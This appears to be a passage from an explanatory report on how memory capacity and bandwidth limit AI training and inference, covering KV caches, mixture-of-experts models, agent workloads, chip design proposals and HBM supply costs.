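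The memory needed per FLOP/s also falls as runs get larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best way to use a larger compute budget was to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs, and parameters grow as the square root of compute. A run that uses 100 times the compute and takes the same time needs 100 times the FLOP/s but only 10 times the memory for weights and running averages.

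By this formula, training a trillion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Finishing in 90 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 39,000 H100s. The model's 16 TB would fill 0.5% of their memory. The model therefore needs only 0.0000004 bytes per FLOP/s of peak compute, about 200 times less than the H100 has. A run with 100 times the compute would need a tenth as much memory per FLOP/s.

Developers have since moved towards smaller models and more data, which reduces the memory requirement further. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 230 billion parameters.

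If clusters keep growing faster than models, the weights might eventually fit in on-chip memory, and much of the work could be done without going through HBM. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes this as a viable option for the future. The 100,000 H100s have about 12 TB of on-chip memory in total, and a trillion weights and their gradients take 4 TB at 16 bits. However, a single copy of the model would have to be spread over a large part of the cluster.

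### Mixture-of-experts models and long contexts

In a dense model, every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It has to store all its parameters, but its FLOPs depend only on the ones active for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token (*Dion3*, 2026). It therefore needs about 34 times as much memory per training FLOP as a dense model trained on the same number of tokens.

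That increase is large, but training clusters have more than enough memory to accommodate it. Kimi K2's developers spread each copy of the model over 256 GPUs. With 80 GB each, those GPUs hold 20 TB, enough for 1.1 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a far larger hypothetical run, which would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. The model would take up 1.2 petabytes, about 0.2% of the memory of that many B200s.

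Mixture-of-experts models also have lower arithmetic intensity, because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. At Kimi K2's sparsity, a batch needs about 10,000 tokens for each weight to be applied to 300 of them. Kimi K2's training batches are far larger, at 67 million tokens each.

Long contexts increase the memory needed for activations. Chips can process a batch of short texts a few at a time, but they must keep the activations of a single long text until they have computed its gradients. A model with 100 layers and Falcon-180B's width of 12,288 numbers needs 2.5 MB per token, even if it stores only one 16-bit vector per token and layer and recomputes everything else. A text of a million tokens would need 2.5 TB, the memory of 31 H100s.

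Developers handle this by splitting the text itself across chips. The split has little effect on most of the model, which processes each token separately, but attention relates tokens to one another, so it requires the chips to exchange data. Attention's arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length, while stored activations grow only in proportion to it, so the memory needed per FLOP falls again for very long texts.

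### How far can a run be split?

Dividing a matrix multiplication among more chips gives each chip a smaller one, with lower arithmetic intensity. Halving all three dimensions cuts the FLOPs by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four. The chips also have to exchange more results over the network, which is much slower than HBM.

With data parallelism, the time a chip spends computing depends on its share of the batch, but the time it spends exchanging gradients does not. How To Scale Your Model calculates that each Google TPU v5p chip needs at least 850 tokens per step to keep this exchange from slowing training, even with all its links devoted to it. For 100,000 chips, that means a batch of at least 85 million tokens. Beyond a "critical batch size", the gradient is already accurate and extra tokens add little. To use more chips efficiently after that point, developers have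 to split the weight matrices or the layers across chips as well, and each method requires its own communication.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest combination of these methods. They used it to estimate how large a training run can get before utilization, the share of peak compute that a run achieves, falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For a three-month run on H100s, they put the limit at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. The A100, though much slower, had a higher limit for dense models, at 3 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI attributes the H100's lower limit to its memory and network bandwidth, which had not kept pace with its compute.

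A second limit comes from latency, the delay before a message arrives. Training steps have to run one after another, and so do the layers within each step. Larger models need more steps, so in a run of fixed length each step must be shorter. With 9 microseconds per operation, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, a three-month run can train a model of at most 400 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs, and adding chips would not raise this limit.

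These estimates assume 20 training tokens per parameter, GPUs that never fail, and nodes of eight GPUs joined by a slower network. They depend most on how batch size and the number of layers grow, because the largest efficient run is proportional to the square of batch size divided by layers. The baseline assumes that batch size grows only as the sixth root of compute. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found faster growth, roughly as the square root of the amount of training data. Using their formula, Epoch AI estimated that utilization would fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs instead. Bergsma and colleagues (2025) also found evidence of square-root growth.

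The limit also depends on the hardware. In the simulator, connecting all the H100s at NVLink speed raised the limit for dense models to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, and also cutting all latencies tenfold raised it to 5 × 10³¹. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink instead of eight, so the original figure of 2 × 10²⁸ is probably too low for current systems, but nobody has published a run large enough to test it. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical run that would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs at 30% utilization, but assumes that developers have solved the coordination problems inside each data center.

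Measurements on smaller clusters do show the effect. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with fully sharded data parallelism and a fixed amount of work per GPU. Going from 128 to 2,048 H100s cut each GPU's speed by 37% but its power use by only 6%. In another test, they kept the total batch at 32 texts of 4,096 tokens and chose the best way to split the work for each number of GPUs. Utilization fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to less than 15% on 256, where each GPU had only 512 tokens.

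Both tests used a small model, and the second an unusually small batch, so the losses came much earlier than they would in a frontier run. In the first setup, splitting the model as well as the data recovered some of the speed. Fernandez and colleagues expect faster GPUs to speed up training only marginally without better networks and more memory per GPU. More memory lets each GPU hold a larger piece of the model or batch, so developers don't have to split the work as finely.

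## Where does the shortage of memory hold AI back?

Inference, the use of a trained model to produce text, strains memory far more than training does because the model generates its answer one token at a time. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so each weight it fetches serves all the prompt's tokens, much as in training. In the second phase, decode, the chip generates the answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must run one token through the entire model before starting the next. Because the weights are too large for on-chip memory, the chip reads every active weight from HBM again for each new token.

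During decode, the chip also has to read stored data about the earlier tokens. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses to relate later tokens to it. Keeping these vectors in memory, in what is called the KV cache, avoids recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the text, and each user has a separate one.

Gholami and colleagues showed how slow decoding is by comparing two early models. GPT-2, which generates text token by token, took far longer than BERT, which processes a text all at once, for about the same number of FLOPs.

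### From one user to three hundred

A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits. Two H100s can hold it, with 160 GB of memory and 6.7 TB/s of bandwidth between them. Reading all the weights for each token takes 140 GB ÷ 6.7 TB/s, or 21 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens per second. Each token takes two FLOPs per parameter, or 140 billion. At 48 tokens per second that makes 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, about 0.3% of the two chips' peak, so faster arithmetic would not speed up the answer.

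Serving many users together raises the percentage of arithmetic capacity in use, because the chips can fetch each weight once and apply it to every user's current token. Going by the H100's ridge point, about 300 users would keep the arithmetic hardware busy.

But each user in a batch needs a separate KV cache, since one user's keys and values are of no use to another. In a model with the layout of LLaMA-3 70B, each token of context adds 0.33 MB to the cache at 16 bits, so a user with 8,000 tokens needs 2.6 GB. The two H100s have 20 GB left after storing the weights, which is enough for seven such users.

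More capacity would allow a larger batch, but bandwidth would still be a limit:

- bytes read per step = weights + (users × cache per user)

As the batch grows, each user's share of the weights shrinks towards zero, while the cache stays at 2.6 GB per user. With 8,000 tokens of context, a new token takes about 160 billion FLOPs, including attention. The arithmetic intensity therefore cannot exceed about 60 FLOPs per byte, a fifth of the ridge point, at any batch size. A batch of 300 users reaches the ridge point only if their texts are very short. Beyond about 1,500 tokens of context per user, no batch is large enough to make compute the limit for this model on H100s.

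### More memory, same compute

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 isolates the effect of memory, because the two chips have the same peak compute but the H200 has more memory (141 GB) and more bandwidth (4.8 TB/s). The table applies the calculation above to both chips. The speeds are upper limits that ignore communication between chips.

| | Two H100s | Two H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left for the KV cache | 20 GB | 142 GB |
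| Users with 8,000 tokens each | 7 | 54 |
| Tokens per second, one user with a short text | 48 | 69 |
| Tokens per second, all users together | 300 | 1,840 |

Output for a single user rises 43%, the same as the increase in bandwidth. Total output rises sixfold, mostly because the extra memory capacity lets many more users share each reading of the weights.

The measured gain from more memory depends on how short of memory the H100 was. In the March 2024 round of MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, Nvidia's H200s generated up to 45% more tokens per second than its H100s when running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A special cooling system contributed up to 14%, and because the gains multiply, that leaves about 27% for the memory. Nvidia ran the model at 8 bits on short texts, so the H100s already had room for large batches, and with large batches speed also depends on compute.

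Capacity made a bigger difference in a later test with a much larger model. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Nvidia racks of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 rack has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200, about 1.5 times the memory capacity and 4-bit compute, and costs 1.2 times as much per hour. Based on those figures, it should deliver at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times, and attributes the excess to the larger memory, which had room for a more efficient way of dividing the model among the GPUs. Because compute also rose, this test isolates the effect of memory less cleanly than the H200 comparison.

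### Serving a trillion-parameter model

For a single user, a mixture-of-experts model decodes quickly because the chip reads only the experts that the current token uses. As the batch grows, its tokens use more of the experts, and soon the chips have to read all of them at every step. Each user contributes only one token per step, so a model like Kimi K2, which needs a batch of about 10,000 tokens, needs about 10,000 users at once.

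Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, a later version of the model, running on a GB200 rack. Its weights take up 500 GB at 4 bits, and the rack can read them in 0.87 milliseconds at peak bandwidth. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI found that compute limited prefill and bandwidth limited decode at every batch size.

Operators can take advantage of this difference by processing one user's prompt while they decode for others, a technique called chunked prefill. The prompt uses arithmetic hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Epoch AI calculated that, with this overlap, compute would become the limit for the whole job at about 870 users per rack. A chip that looks badly unbalanced during decode can therefore be well used overall if there are enough prompts to process.

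Epoch AI then fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs. In the best fit, the GPUs reached 65% of their peak compute but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The delay covers communication between GPUs, scheduling and uneven use of the experts, and it is almost six times the ideal time for reading the weights. With few users, then, this delay may be the main obstacle on a large rack, rather than compute or memory. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) also treats the delay in synchronizing chips as a separate limit, alongside compute, bandwidth and capacity.

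### Ways to get by with less memory

The simplest remedy is to store the model's weights at lower precision. At 4 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to 35 GB, and reading it takes a quarter of the time it takes at 16 bits. However, lower precision adds rounding error, which can make answers worse.

Developers can also shrink the KV cache. Kimi K2.6 stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of full keys and values. At 8 bits, it needs about 35 kilobytes per token, while the LLaMA-3 layout would need 164 kilobytes. The compressed version requires three to four times as many FLOPs for attention during decode, but this is worthwhile when the arithmetic hardware would otherwise be idle.

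Speculative decoding makes a similar trade. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI put the gain at 3x for decoding and 1.6x to 2x for the whole job. The gain disappears once compute becomes the limit.

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate chips, which lets them choose hardware and batch sizes to suit each phase. But they give up the overlap of chunked prefill and have to send the KV cache across a network. Sending the cache for an 8,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 50 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit link. If the mix of long prompts and long answers changes, one group of chips may also sit idle while the other is overloaded.

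Groq and Cerebras built chips that kept the whole model in on-chip memory, which is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per byte. Groq's first chip held 230 MB, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needed more than 300 of them. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), language models soon outgrew such chips, and both companies had to add external memory.

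Nvidia addresses the shortage by pooling the HBM of a whole rack. The 72 GPUs of a Rubin rack hold 20.7 TB, enough for 40 copies of Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits, or for one copy and a very large KV cache. But when a model is spread over 72 GPUs, they must exchange small messages at every layer, so network delays take up more of the time for each token.

### Should memory lead chip design?

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, argue that designers build chips with the wrong priorities for inference. (David Patterson also co-wrote *Roofline* and the textbook that lists Amdahl's rule.) They point out that no GPU or TPU was designed solely for running language models, and that earlier inference chips were mostly scaled-down training chips, a design that suits prefill but not decode. Ma and Patterson would put memory and the connections between chips first. For those connections, they would prioritize low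 delay over high bandwidth, because decode sends many small messages.

Part of their case is that Nvidia's 64-bit arithmetic became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth grew 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening. The 64-bit comparison is weak for AI, which does not use 64-bit numbers. Since the H100, Nvidia has also increased bandwidth faster than 16-bit compute. But the gap between 4-bit compute and bandwidth has widened.

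Their evidence on cost is stronger. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of HBM rose by 35%, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make. The price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory, by contrast, fell to 54% of its 2022 level by 2025. Memory chips are also getting denser more slowly. A fourfold increase in the density of a memory die used to take three to six years, but the one that began in 2014 will take more than ten.

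One of their proposals is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory in the same way as HBM. A stack would hold 512 GB, against 48 GB for a comparable HBM4 stack, with the same read bandwidth. But it would use up to twice the power and take microseconds to begin each read. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit weights, which stay fixed during inference, and reference texts that seldom change, but not a KV cache, which grows with every token.

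Another proposal is to stack memory directly above or below the processor, so that data can travel through many short vertical connections. This raises bandwidth and saves power, but the stack is hard to cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor more slowly, since decode would gain little from the extra FLOP/s. They are less keen on putting processors inside the memory chips. That gives even more bandwidth, but programmers would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate.

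### Agents and long contexts

The shortage of memory limits AI most when contexts are long. Epoch AI estimated the total output of all the Blackwell GPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens per second per user. With 8,000 tokens of input per 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 16 times as much input, or 128,000 tokens, they could produce only 500 million, a 40-fold drop.

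Some of that drop comes from compute, because the estimate assumes that the chips process each prompt from scratch. Agents, which work through a task in many steps, mostly avoid this by reusing the KV cache from earlier steps. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In the last request of an example session, 234,900 tokens come from the KV cache and the chips process only 1,600 new ones before generating the answer.

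Reuse saves a lot of arithmetic but takes up memory. For Kimi K2.6, a session of that length has a cache of 8.3 GB, so a GB300 rack has room for about 2,400 of them. At its peak bandwidth, the rack could decode about 1,900 sessions at once at 35 tokens per second each, but at 30% of the peak it could decode only about 530. The remaining capacity can hold the caches of agents that are waiting for a program to finish, since those caches aren't being read. Operators also move caches to cheaper memory or solid-state drives, as SemiAnalysis notes, and must bring them back quickly when the agent resumes.

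Reinforcement learning brings the same problem into training. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and developers use the scores to adjust the weights. Generating a token takes a third as many FLOPs as training on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total. But if generation runs at 5% of peak compute and training at 40%, generation takes up almost three quarters of the chips' time. Developers can use more of the chips' compute during generation by running very large batches, since nobody is waiting for the answers, but the batch shrinks towards the end, when only the longest attempts are still running.

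### Memory as a cost and a bottleneck

Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimated in May 2026 that HBM made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. Nvidia sells its chips for several times what the parts cost, so memory is a much smaller share of what customers pay.

Supply has been the tighter constraint. Somala estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used around 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12% of the advanced production capacity for processors. Factories could have made many more processors, but there was little HBM left to go with them. Access to memory also affects how much AI compute China can produce. Somala expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

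Elmeleegy wrote for Nvidia in November (*More Performance From Every Byte*, 2026) that memory supply was tightening and prices were rising, and that both trends would probably continue in the near term.

Demand may be growing faster than any of this hardware. Epoch AI put the world's potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply for a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold. At those rates, large models with long contexts would become scarce first, and their prices would rise. The demand figures are rough, drawn from Google's traffic, an estimate of worldwide token use, and the habits of heavy users at Meta and Apple, with no information about the size of the models. Smaller models keep catching up with older large ones, so ordinary users could keep the capabilities they have now even if the best models became expensive.

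### What FLOP counts miss

Inference has nevertheless improved faster than FLOP/s. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to capture the difference. Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of compute therefore rose by almost 80%. Projecting the number of agents from FLOP/s alone would have given a figure more than 40% too low.

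Elmeleegy reports a far larger gap between growth in memory and growth in output. From Blackwell Ultra (the GPU in the GB300) to Rubin, HBM capacity per GPU rose by only about 3%, but output per dollar on the AgentX benchmark rose by up to 30 times. The 30-fold figure is a vendor's best case. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and 4-bit compute rose 2.3-fold, but neither increase is close to 30-fold. The rest must come from networking, software and the choice of a setting in which the older rack does badly.

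Forecasters can also use memory supply to estimate how many AI agents could run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) converted projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300 GPUs. They concluded that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. This method avoids counting processors that would have no memory, but assuming a fixed number of agents per gigabyte will give too low an estimate if engineers keep getting more work out of each gigabyte.
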